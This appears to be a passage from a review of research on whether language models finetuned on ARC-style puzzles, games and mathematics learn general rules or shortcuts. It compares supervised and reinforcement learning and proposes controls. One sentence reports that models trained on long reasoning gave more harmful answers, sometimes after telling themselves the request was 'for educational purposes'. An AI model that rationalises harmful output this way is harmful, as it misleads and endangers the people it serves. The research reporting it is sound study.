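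For classification, all five judgments must be right. The faulty pairs include real human mistakes, outputs from other grids and outputs from deliberately damaged programs. Human mistakes were the hardest for the models to reject.

Beger and colleagues tested five leading models from early 2026 on ARC's 400 public training puzzles, mostly with little reasoning time. They also made 50 new puzzles by hand, called P-ARC, which the models could not have seen.

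| Model | ARC: output grid | ARC: all five uses | ARC: all five, if independent | P-ARC: output grid | P-ARC: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

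On the public puzzles, the models score between 63% and 89% on the ordinary test, but between 21% and 58% when all five uses must succeed. Their ranking also changes. Kimi has the lowest score on output grids but matches Claude on the five uses.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Requiring five successes lowers a score even if no single use is especially hard. GPT-5.4 scored between 73.6% and 85.1% on the separate uses, averaging 80.7%, close to its 84.2% on ordinary output grids. If success on each use were independent of the others, it would pass all five on 34.0% of puzzles (0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851). If it always either grasped a rule fully or missed it, it could pass all five on up to 73.6%, its lowest separate score. It actually passed all five on 46.6%, which is closer to the 34.0% expected under independence.

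Much of the inconsistency also appears when the same test is repeated. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but it passed all five in both runs on only 146. Beger and colleagues tested this on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five uses. Trying each use once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single use five times exposed one in 20.2%, about four-fifths as often. If constrained generation, the least stable use under repetition, is excluded, the two rates are almost equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

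Such frequent failures still give reason to doubt that GPT-5.4 had a firm grasp of the rules. But PotARCin seems to measure general unreliability more than how often a model's rule works for one purpose but not another. Beger and colleagues also report no human scores on the five uses, so we don't know how often people who understood a rule would make mistakes.

GPT-5.4's programs were much more consistent than its other answers. Given ten new sets of questions for each of the 20 puzzles, GPT-5.4 failed at least one set on 15 puzzles. All of these failures came from its other answers. The programs' results stayed the same even with up to 10,000 extra grids.

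Across the five models, between 57% and 79% of the programs passed when the test grids resembled the original examples, but only about 3% passed on grids from the RE-ARC generators. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to RE-ARC's broader versions of the rules, which is a fair explanation for puzzles like the grey-cell one. But where RE-ARC only makes the grids larger, a program that uses the intended rule should still pass, so shortcuts may explain some of the failures.

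### When a model contradicts its own program

The models had to write programs, so Beger and colleagues could use each program to check the same model's other answers. They considered only programs that solved both the puzzle's worked examples and its test grid. When the model answered another question correctly, the program agreed with the answer 99.1% of the time on ARC and 94.0% on P-ARC. When the model answered incorrectly, the program agreed 21.1% of the time on ARC and 17.1% on P-ARC. They conclude that models' answers often contradict a rule the models have written correctly.

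This contrast is less striking than it sounds, because a correct program has to disagree with most wrong answers, which almost guarantees low agreement in those cases. How often models erred after writing a correct program is more informative. On ARC, with counts pooled across the five models, they misjudged 7% of the individual pairs in classification, and got 16% of the generated pairs and 10% of the inversions wrong. On P-ARC the figures were 19%, 40% and 30%, though from far fewer cases.

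In these cases the model had worked out the rule at least once, so the rule wasn't too hard for it to find. But it answered each question without seeing its program, so it had to infer the rule again. It may have found a different rule the second time, as o3 often did in repeated runs on ConceptARC. A model that could keep and run its program would probably avoid many of these errors.

P-ARC's lower scores might also reflect poor transfer from public puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4's predecessor o3 reportedly trained on ARC's training puzzles, and the other models probably did too. On ordinary output grids, the five models scored between 63% and 89% on those puzzles and between 17% and 64% on P-ARC. But Beger and colleagues estimate that P-ARC is harder than ARC-AGI-1, and they checked only that at least one colleague could solve each puzzle. Without a proper measure of difficulty, we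 can't tell how much of the drop comes from the puzzles being new.

### Ten test inputs for each rule

A shortcut is more likely to fail when it is tested on more grids. ConceptARC has only three test grids per puzzle, and Claude's rule for overlapping shapes would have worked on all three. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator that makes each puzzle from a layout, a selector and an action. The layout might be a hollow rectangle with dots in and around it. The selector picks which objects to change, such as the dots inside the rectangle, and the action might turn them green.

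They used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test inputs. The best language model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the test inputs. It solved at least one input for 93.21% of puzzles, but all ten for only 23.17%.

Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models often fail to apply an inferred rule consistently. Arithmetic alone would produce a steep drop, so the fall from 93% to 23% is not enough to show that Qwen relied on shortcuts that worked for only some inputs. The table compares Qwen with three imaginary solvers that have the same average score.

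| Solver | Average | At least one of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on each input independently | 63.5% | almost 100% | 1% |
| Always gets all ten right or all ten wrong | 63.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Finds the rule for 71% of puzzles, then gets 89.4% of grids right | 63.5% | 71% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.5% | 93.2% | 23.2% |

Qwen solves all ten inputs for 23% of puzzles. A solver with an independent 63.5% chance on each input would do so for only about 1% (0.635¹⁰), so Qwen is far more consistent than that. But a solver that never uses shortcuts could also score 23%. If it found the intended rule for 71% of puzzles, filled in 89.4% of grids correctly on those puzzles, and got nothing right on the rest, it would solve all ten inputs for 23% of puzzles (0.71 × 0.894¹⁰). A success rate that falls as more inputs are required therefore doesn't prove that a model uses shortcuts.

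But this solver gets at least one input right for only 71% of puzzles, compared with Qwen's 93%. Slips in applying a known rule therefore don't explain Qwen's correct answers on roughly a fifth of the puzzles. Qwen may have used shortcuts that work on some inputs. Or, since it answered each puzzle's ten test inputs separately, it may have inferred the right rule on some attempts and not others.

Faulty puzzles may also lower the score, but they probably aren't the main cause. A reviewer found problems in 6.2% of the puzzles. The team corrected them, and a second review found problems in only four of the 1,600 puzzles. For 68.88% of puzzles, every test input had a correct answer from at least one model.

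Qwen scored much higher on the original ConceptARC, at 86.67%. Mondorf and colleagues judge the new puzzles to be no harder, so they suspect that some models had trained on the originals, which have been public since 2023. That would be another case of skill that doesn't carry over well to similar puzzles. But the two sets also differ in other ways, such as how they show a count. ConceptARC usually uses a separate bar, while ConceptARC-100 draws coloured bars or stripes over the input grid. Qwen's accuracy on counting fell from 91% on ConceptARC to 33% on ConceptARC-100.

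### From three worked examples to 24

Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC, the small image network that learns a separate code for each puzzle, on the worked examples in ConceptARC-100. With three examples per puzzle, it solved 17.59% of the test inputs, and it solved all ten of a puzzle's test inputs for 2% of puzzles. They suspected that it had learned partial rules or shortcuts from so few examples, so they generated 24 examples per puzzle and trained it again. It then solved 77.4% of the same test inputs, and all ten for 58.3% of puzzles.

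VARC's answers became more consistent as well as more accurate. It got all ten right for 58.3% of puzzles. With a success rate of 77.4%, that share would be only about 8% if successes were independent, and it could be at most 77.4%. VARC therefore reached three-quarters of its maximum, up from 11% with three examples, when it got all ten right for 2% of puzzles. Qwen's 23.2% is only 37% of its own maximum.

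We would expect this if extra examples rule out shortcuts. Suppose each false rule fits a random example a quarter of the time. It will fit three examples one time in 64, so if there are hundreds of false rules, a few will usually fit all three, but almost none would fit 24.

But VARC was trained from scratch, and the change also raised its training set from 4,800 pairs of grids to 38,400. The extra pairs may have taught it to recolour or move objects more accurately in any puzzle. Training it on eight times as many puzzles, with three examples each, would help separate the effect of more examples per puzzle from the effect of more training pairs overall. VARC's 77.4% is higher than any language model's score, but the language models had only three examples of each rule.

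### Puzzles grouped by operation

Mondorf and colleagues also examined which puzzles the models represent in similar ways. They recorded Qwen's internal activity just after the third worked example and averaged it over eight different sets of examples for the same puzzle. They then compared a puzzle with two others, one with the same action and one with a different action, and checked whether its activity was closer to that of the puzzle with the same action. If the activity were unrelated to the action, this would be true half the time.

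In the early layers, Qwen grouped puzzles mainly by layout. In a later layer, puzzles with the same action were closer 73.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the same concept, 62.5% for the same layout and 57.7% for the same selector. Puzzles with the same action might look alike, so the team repeated the test using only puzzles with the same type of layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. The figure for actions fell only to 71.6%. The pattern was stronger in VARC's learned codes, at 86.2% for actions and 54.8% for selectors.

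Both models therefore represent an operation, such as moving an object, similarly across puzzles with quite different rules, which is hard to explain if they stored each puzzle as an unrelated item. Concepts also have some influence. When Deliège and colleagues matched 80 ARC evaluation puzzles to the ConceptARC puzzles with the closest codes in VARC, the matched puzzle's concept was appropriate in 36.3% of cases. They put chance at about 6%, but it was actually higher because a puzzle could have up to three appropriate concepts.

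A rule specifies both an operation and what to apply it to, so recolouring the dots inside a rectangle and recolouring the dots outside it are different rules. A model that recognised the recolouring but was unsure which dots to recolour would get some test inputs right and others wrong. The errors LeGris and colleagues reconstructed fit this description quite well. In the most common kind, the solver applied the right operation but chose the wrong feature to guide it, such as position instead of rarity. This kind accounted for about 64% of the errors they could reproduce for Qwen and 45% for people.

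The figures for selectors can be low even when a model encodes which objects to change. Among VARC's codes for puzzles that expand shapes, those for shapes inside a region form a separate cluster from those for shapes outside it. But the selector affects the overall distances less than the operation does.

Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the models rely on these clusters when they answer. They suggest testing this by shifting a model's internal activity for one puzzle towards the cluster for another operation and checking whether the model applies that operation instead.

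## When training does carry over

VARC answered more consistently after training on more examples of each puzzle, so how much a model relies on shortcuts may depend a good deal on how researchers train it. A wider debate began in 2025 over whether language models learn more general skills from rewards than from imitating answers. The experiments use card games, box-pushing puzzles and mathematics instead of coloured grids. Several show substantial transfer, and they suggest why some of the grid experiments showed so little.

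### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

Most of the finetuning described so far is supervised, which means that the model trains on correct answers that someone else supplies. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers, as in the experiment with random rewards, except that here a program checks whether each answer is correct. For a puzzle x, training tries to increase the expected reward

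Σ P(y | x) · r(x, y)

where the sum runs over every answer y that the model might write, and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Supervised training makes one particular text more probable. Reinforcement learning favours any text that ends in a correct answer, so the model can keep whichever of its own methods works.

Nobody can add up all the possible answers, so training relies on samples. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same puzzle, and answer i gets the score

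Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with positive scores more probable and the others less probable. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. A model that never gets an answer right therefore needs some other training first.

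### A card game with a new rule

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised finetuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game. The model gets four cards and has to combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. The prompt includes the values of the face cards. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

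Suppose the hand is a king, an ace, a 2 and a 4, with the ace worth 1. If the king is worth 10, one solution is 10 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 24. If the king is worth 13, the same formula gives 30, but (13 − 1) × (4 − 2) = 24 works. A model that has learned to read the rule and then do the arithmetic can solve both versions, but one that has learned to treat every king as a 10 will keep producing formulas for the old rule.

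Chu and colleagues also used a navigation task, following directions through city streets. The model trained on compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised training, then continued with either more supervised training or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives the results under the new rules. Card scores are the share of hands solved, and navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct.

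| Task | Starting point | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved all four scores under the new rule, while supervised training lowered them all and removed the model's existing ability to navigate in text. Reinforcement learning helped even more when the rule stayed the same and only the pictures changed. Training on black-suited cards with reinforcement learning raised the model's success on red ones from 23.6% to 41.2%, while supervised training lowered it to 13.7%.

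The paper's title is still too strong for the card game. Reinforcement learning added only about three points under the new rule, and the model failed on 85% of hands. Part of that gain depended on a checking program that commented on each wrong formula and let the model try again. With ten rounds of checking, the gain under the new rule was 5.99 points, but with one round it was only 0.48.

Carry-over also depended on the supervised training that came before reinforcement learning. Every run without supervised training failed, because the model's output rambled and the checker could find no answer to reward. After too much supervised training, the model kept using the old card values, and reinforcement learning couldn't correct this.

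### Why the supervised models failed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected the training prompts were to blame. The sentence giving the value of the face cards was the same in every training example, so a model could ignore it without losing accuracy. Gendron and colleagues' pointer puzzles had the same weakness.

They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the models trained with the commands up, down, left and right, but the commands were renamed in the test prompts, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4. After supervised training on answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary puzzles and none with renamed commands.

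Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" version in which the prompt specifies numbers but the game accepts only the old words. A model that can no longer solve the puzzle should fail here too, but one that ignores the new instructions should do well. Qwen solved 93%, so it could still play Sokoban but was ignoring the instruction to use numbers. The pointer experiment had no such check.

Varying the instructions during training fixed this. In Sokoban, each example used four random words as commands and explained what they meant. Qwen's success with unfamiliar commands rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, and its success in the fake version fell to zero.

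The card game is more complicated. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where "worked reasoning" means the training answers included the steps leading to the formula.

| Training | Face cards = 10 (as trained) | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four | New rule in prompt, old rule scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 68% |
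| Answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning, one rule | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% | 0% |

Varying the rule raised Llama's score from 0% to 64% when the face cards were worth 5, but only to 6% when they were worth 11, 12 and 13, the values in Chu and colleagues' original test. Varied prompts alone made almost no difference on that test, although Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported.

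The original test evidently changed two things at once. The prompt stated a new rule, and that rule introduced numbers that never appeared in the training hands. A model trained only on answers can learn to follow a new rule and still be unable to do arithmetic with a 13. Training on worked reasoning handled both changes, even with one fixed rule. A model that writes out the values of its cards before combining them has to apply the rule at some point, and it can then do the arithmetic in small steps it has already learned.

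Harder Sokoban puzzles gave mixed results. The models were trained on six-by-six grids with one box. On ten-by-ten grids, Qwen scored 64% after training on answers alone, 53% with worked reasoning, and 74% with worked reasoning and varied commands. So the model trained on answers alone could still solve many puzzles on larger grids, but it scored only 19% on large grids with two boxes.

These results show that supervised training can produce strong transfer, but they are weaker evidence that it can replace reinforcement learning. The supervised models copied worked reasoning from a Qwen3-8B that Lin and colleagues had already trained on the same games by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also picked the checkpoint of each model with the highest average on the tests in the table (excluding the fake one), which probably makes all the scores a little too high. Reinforcement learning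 also seems to have gone badly for Llama on Sokoban, where the model solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles.

### From mathematics to other subjects

The new rules in these games are similar to the old ones. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for transfer between less similar tasks, from mathematics to subjects such as science, coding and conversation. They tested more than 20 published models and trained their own from Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, including its reasoning.

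| Average score | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning both improved overall results on four tests of other reasoning, but nearly all of the supervised gain came from one test, on planning, where the score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. On the other three, the supervised model's average went from 36.6% to 37.5%, compared with 46.2% for reinforcement learning.

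Huan and colleagues summarise transfer by dividing a model's average relative gain on other tests by its relative gain on mathematics and multiplying by 100. This index can mislead when the gain on mathematics is small. Their second supervised model, trained on solutions without the long reasoning, improved only from 27.7% to 32.3% on mathematics. Its index for other reasoning is 741.5, far above the 79.6 for reinforcement learning. The planning test again explains the high index, because the model's average relative change on the other three tests was slightly negative.

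Some of the apparent losses may also be due to the format of the answers. The first supervised model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, a test of truthfulness. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.8% for the same base model after training on mathematics with long reasoning. The two teams' scores for the model before training also differ, at 35.7% and 54.7%, so they can't have tested it in the same way. The 2.3% may largely reflect replies that the scoring program couldn't read, as with LLaMA2's early scores on ACRE.

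Reinforcement learning changed the model less than supervised finetuning did. Huan and colleagues compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with the original model's, using a measure that is zero when the two are identical. On instruction-following prompts, the difference was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 for the second supervised model. They suggest that training a model on its own answers strengthens some of its behaviours and leaves the rest alone, while training it to imitate another model's long solutions also changes behaviour unrelated to mathematics.

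### Longer training and more solutions

Ren and colleagues argue that many supervised models looked narrow because their training stopped too early. After one pass through 20,480 mathematics examples, they too found weak transfer. Over eight passes, however, scores on several other subjects fell, then recovered and ended above the original model's. The model's replies became very long during the dip and shortened again as accuracy improved.

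They also trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic game much like Chu and colleagues' card game. The table compares Countdown training with training on real mathematics for Qwen3-14B-Base.

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Coding | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
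| Mathematics, final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Countdown, with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on a toy game raised the model's score on competition mathematics by 27 points, while training on thousands of real mathematics problems without the reasoning raised it by about two. The game contains no geometry or algebra, so the model can't have learned the content of the competition problems from it. Ren and colleagues think it learned general procedures, such as checking a result and going back after a dead end. The model's original training text probably included such procedures, so finetuning may mainly have made it use them more often.

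This differs from the transfer that the puzzle experiments looked for. A model that learns to check its work will improve on many datasets without learning the rule behind any of them. Gendron and colleagues trained LLaMA2 on answers alone, and a single-letter answer gives a model little opportunity to learn a procedure.

Stronger models benefited much more. InternLM2.5-20B, trained on the same Countdown data, improved only from 1.7% to 2.3% on competition mathematics. Smaller models gained little or got worse, even when they were both trained and tested on mathematics, and they tended to write longer answers without reasoning better. Unwanted behavior also carried over. Models trained on long reasoning gave more harmful answers, sometimes after stating in their reasoning that a request was "for educational purposes".

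Unequal amounts of data may explain another part of the gap between supervised training and reinforcement learning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that in a typical comparison a supervised model sees one correct solution per problem, while reinforcement learning uses eight attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve tasks from other areas. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8% to 43.8%, and supervised training with one solution per problem did worse.

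Supervised training nearly matched reinforcement learning when Hou and colleagues gave it as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions eliminated the remaining difference. LLaMA2 also benefited from shuffled answers on RAVEN, but the explanation may be different here, because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps. Hou and colleagues also found that larger sets of solutions included more of the rarer methods, and that the trained models used these methods to solve problems in other areas.

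With the best mixture of data, supervised training transferred better than reinforcement learning. But 90% of that mixture came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. The result shows that supervised training can pass on a general skill once suitable solutions have been produced.

Answer format also complicates this comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, one of the supervised models scored 1.1% and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. Guessing would score about 10% or more, so at least part of that difference must come from unusable answers. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that format can also account for gains, including a study in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores.

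### Analogy as a late stage of training

The models in all these experiments had already been trained on enormous amounts of text, so it is hard to know what they learned from finetuning. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* by training tiny networks from scratch on invented facts.

The facts describe two groups whose members are related in the same way. Suppose that in one office Ann hired Bo, Bo trained Cal and Cal advises Ann. In another, Xi hired Yu, Yu trained Zed and Zed advises Xi. Someone who learns that Ann corresponds to Xi can work out that Bo corresponds to Yu, because Ann hired Bo and Xi hired Yu.

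Minegishi and colleagues trained the network on single relations, two-step chains (such as "Ann's recruit trained Cal") and some of the correspondences between groups. They held out other chains and correspondences for testing. The network first memorised its training facts, then learned to complete new chains, and only later found the held-out correspondences.

This last step was also the most fragile. It never happened with only 100 kinds of relation, perhaps because having so few makes the members of a group hard to tell apart. With 1,000 kinds, the network sometimes learned the correspondences and later lost them. Holding out 90% of the correspondences also prevented analogy, as did strong weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, although moderate weight decay made analogy appear sooner. Larger networks were steadily better at chains, but networks of width 128 or 256 learned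 analogy more often than those of width 64 or 512.

When the network did succeed, its embeddings for the two groups had taken on the same arrangement. One fixed shift f then turned each member into its counterpart:

embedding of Yu ≈ embedding of Bo + f

Memorising the correspondences one by one would not require this arrangement of embeddings, so the geometry is better evidence of a learned rule than accuracy alone. Accuracy is also a rough measure here because the standard setting has only ten correspondences, and holding out a tenth of them leaves one to test in each run, though the experiments also covered other sizes.

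If finetuned language models go through similar stages, they could score near-perfectly on the training puzzles well before they gain any general skill. The dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues observed loosely fits this idea. But more training doesn't reliably produce general skill. Ren and colleagues' models got worse again under their most aggressive schedule, and Yun and colleagues had already trained LLaMA2's embeddings for up to 50 passes through each dataset.

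The order of training can also matter. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) analysed this mathematically for a very simple network. In their example, the network learns that a pika has feathers, that a finch has feathers and that a pika is a bird. (Real pikas are furry mammals, but the test doesn't require true facts.) It then has to conclude that a finch is a bird.

A matrix V in the network turns each animal's embedding into an internal representation. If the network learns that both animals have feathers, training pushes the two representations in the same direction, until

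cosine similarity of V·pika and V·finch ≈ 1

The next layer can then barely tell the two animals apart, so whatever it learns about the pika also applies to the finch. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens when the network learns all the facts together or learns the shared features first. If the network learns that the pika is a bird before it learns what the two animals share, it can fit every training fact and still get the analogy wrong.

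The proof may make the second order look worse than it is in practice, because it lets only the last layer change in the second phase of training, so representations that were not aligned in the first phase never will be. However, Xu and colleagues report that experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters broadly agree with the theory. For puzzles, this suggests that a skill learned on one dataset will carry over more easily if the model already represents the second dataset similarly, but nobody has tested this prediction on RAVEN or ARC.

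### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Some of the largest models reportedly trained on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles, so testing them on the two harder versions ARC Prize has since released could show whether that training transfers. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as the original. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out how each game works and what counts as winning.

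| Version | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3: 87.5% (December 2024) | Claude Opus 5: 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2, commercial models | Claude Opus 4.5: 37.6% (end of 2025) | – |
| ARC-AGI-2, contest entries | Best entry: 24% (2025) | Best entry: 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.4: 0.3% (around launch) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

ARC Prize published the 2025 figures for ARC-AGI-2 and, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the figures for Astra. The o3 score is from Codesota's *ARC-AGI-1*, a collection of benchmark results, and the launch scores for ARC-AGI-3 are from a copy of the leaderboard on the forum Elektrine. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest contest results. The scores come from different sets of hidden and public tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

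Claude Opus 4.6, which reportedly trained on ARC-AGI-1, solved 87.6% of the public training puzzles in Beger and colleagues' tests but only 0.2% of ARC-AGI-3 around the launch. This gap may overstate the failure to transfer, because ARC-AGI-3 also tests exploration, planning and the choice of goals, which static grid puzzles don't require. A model could have mastered rule-finding and still have failed ARC-AGI-3.

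The software around the model also greatly affects its score. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Each comparison used the same model weights, so a low score on ARC-AGI-3 can come from forgetting earlier moves.

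The rise to 99.9% is just as hard to interpret as evidence of transfer. Measuring transfer requires knowing what a model trained on and how well it did beforehand. Gendron and colleagues knew both for LLaMA2. Companies rarely publish their training data, and a new model usually differs from the last in size, training text and training methods all at once. Astra may have become better at working out unfamiliar rules in general, or it may have trained on many games of the same kind. In the second case, its score would show what Chollet calls local generalisation, as Qwen3's success did on new puzzles from families it had trained on.

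Hidden test tasks guard against memorised answers but can't distinguish these two cases, because a company could train on similar games without seeing the hidden ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, also warns that ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks have passed through commercial systems and might have leaked. The report lists 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 as ARC-AGI-2's public training set, so training on the first version is a normal way to prepare for the second.

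ARC Prize's description of how Astra played is more informative than the score. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track its position and plan moves. It also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, which would be difficult without an accurate idea of how the games work. This is good evidence that Astra finds rules, but it doesn't show how much Astra benefited from practice on similar games.

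That question would be easier to answer using the contest entries. According to Faisal, all the winning systems are open source and run offline, including the one that scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and the one that won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Other researchers could retrain them without some of the practice puzzles and measure how much accuracy drops, as ARC Prize did with HRM.

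## How to test for a rule rather than a regularity

With planning, a researcher can measure how much of a finetuning gain carries over to a second dataset and use controls to rule out competing explanations for any drop one at a time.

### How much of the gain survives

Retained gain compares the improvement on a new test set with the improvement on the original one:

retained gain = (finetuned − untuned accuracy on the new set) / (finetuned − untuned accuracy on the original set)

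A retained gain of 1 means finetuning helped as much on the new set as on the original, and 0 means it didn't help on the new set. This isn't a standard measure, and Gendron and colleagues don't report it, but their scores are enough to calculate it. Finetuning on text raised LLaMA2's accuracy from 13.5% to 97.7% on single-figure puzzles in text and from 7.3% to 55.7% on four-figure ones. The retained gain is (0.557 − 0.073) / (0.977 − 0.135), or about 0.57. For the model finetuned on symbols and tested on nested figures in symbols, it is (0.064 − 0.001) / (0.938 − 0.114), or about 0.08.

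| Finetuned on | One figure, other notation | Four figures, text | Four figures, symbols | Nested, text | Nested, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Symbols | 1.01 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.08 |

The model finetuned on symbols kept 93% of its gain on nested figures in one notation and 8% in the other. Its training transferred too unevenly to summarize in one number, so a researcher should report retained gain separately for each test set.

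The measure is misleading when the untuned model scores below chance. LLaMA2 got 0.0% of the nested text puzzles right before finetuning, so part of its later gain may come from learning to give a valid answer. If we use chance (12.5%) as the baseline for both sets, the text-tuned model's retained gain on those puzzles falls from 0.64 to 0.48. Both values for nested figures in symbols become slightly negative because the models scored below chance on them.

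Huan and colleagues' transferability index has a worse problem with low baselines, because it divides each gain by the untuned score. The text-tuned model scored 55.7% on four-figure text puzzles, where its index would be about 106. It scored only 8.5% on nested figures in symbols, but its index there would be about 1,350 because the untuned score was 0.1%. On nested figures in text, the untuned score was zero, so the index would be undefined.

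Retained gain doesn't divide by the untuned score, but like the index, it becomes unstable when the original gain is small. For example, Huan and colleagues' second supervised model gained little on mathematics and would have a retained gain of about 3. Researchers should therefore report both gains next to the ratio.

Repeating the training with different random seeds is also important. Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo-2 checkpoint 16 times with random rewards, using answers that an earlier checkpoint had written. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Results from supervised finetuning probably vary less, but a retained gain from a single run could still be well above or below the average.

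### How much could have survived

A retained gain of 0.57 may mean that the model carried over only part of its skill. It may also mean that four-figure puzzles are harder for any model of that size, however it is trained. To tell these apart, a researcher needs another copy of the model, finetuned directly on the new set with the same method and number of examples. Its score is a ceiling for the transferred model:

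share of attainable gain = (transferred − untuned accuracy) / (directly finetuned − untuned accuracy)

All these scores are on the new set. Gendron and colleagues didn't finetune a model on the four-figure puzzles, so we don't know the highest score that direct finetuning could reach. The transferred model's score of 55.7% would represent 92% of the attainable gain if direct finetuning reached 60%, but only 53% if it reached 98%. The retained gain would be 0.57 in both cases.

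Nishat and colleagues also trained models directly on large grids, which gives their grid-size test a ceiling. Those models did much better on large grids than the models trained on small grids, so the difficulty of large grids alone doesn't explain the small-grid models' drop in performance.

A ceiling can also be too high, because the directly finetuned model may learn shortcuts that work only on the new set. On the original RAVEN, it could learn to find the answer from the options alone. The transferred model would then look worse, even if it had learned more about the rules. The new set's answer options should therefore be repaired before anyone measures a ceiling on it.

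### Controls and what they rule out

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | Tests the model before finetuning | The model could already solve the new puzzles |
| Shuffled labels | Finetunes a copy on the same puzzles with randomly reassigned answers | The benefit came from practice with the wording or answer format |
| One surface change | Keeps the rule and changes, for example, only the grid size | The drop came from a different rule |
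| Unseen generators | Leaves whole task families out of training | The model recognised a family and recalled its rule |
| Changed symbols | Renames the colours, letters or digits | The model relied on particular symbols or their usual order |
| Removed identifiers | Blanks out the puzzle's code, or the worked examples in a prompt | The model answered from the test input alone |
| Several inputs per rule | Tests each rule on many new grids | A partial rule happened to work once |
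| Stated rule | Asks for the rule in words or as a program | A correct answer came from an unintended rule |

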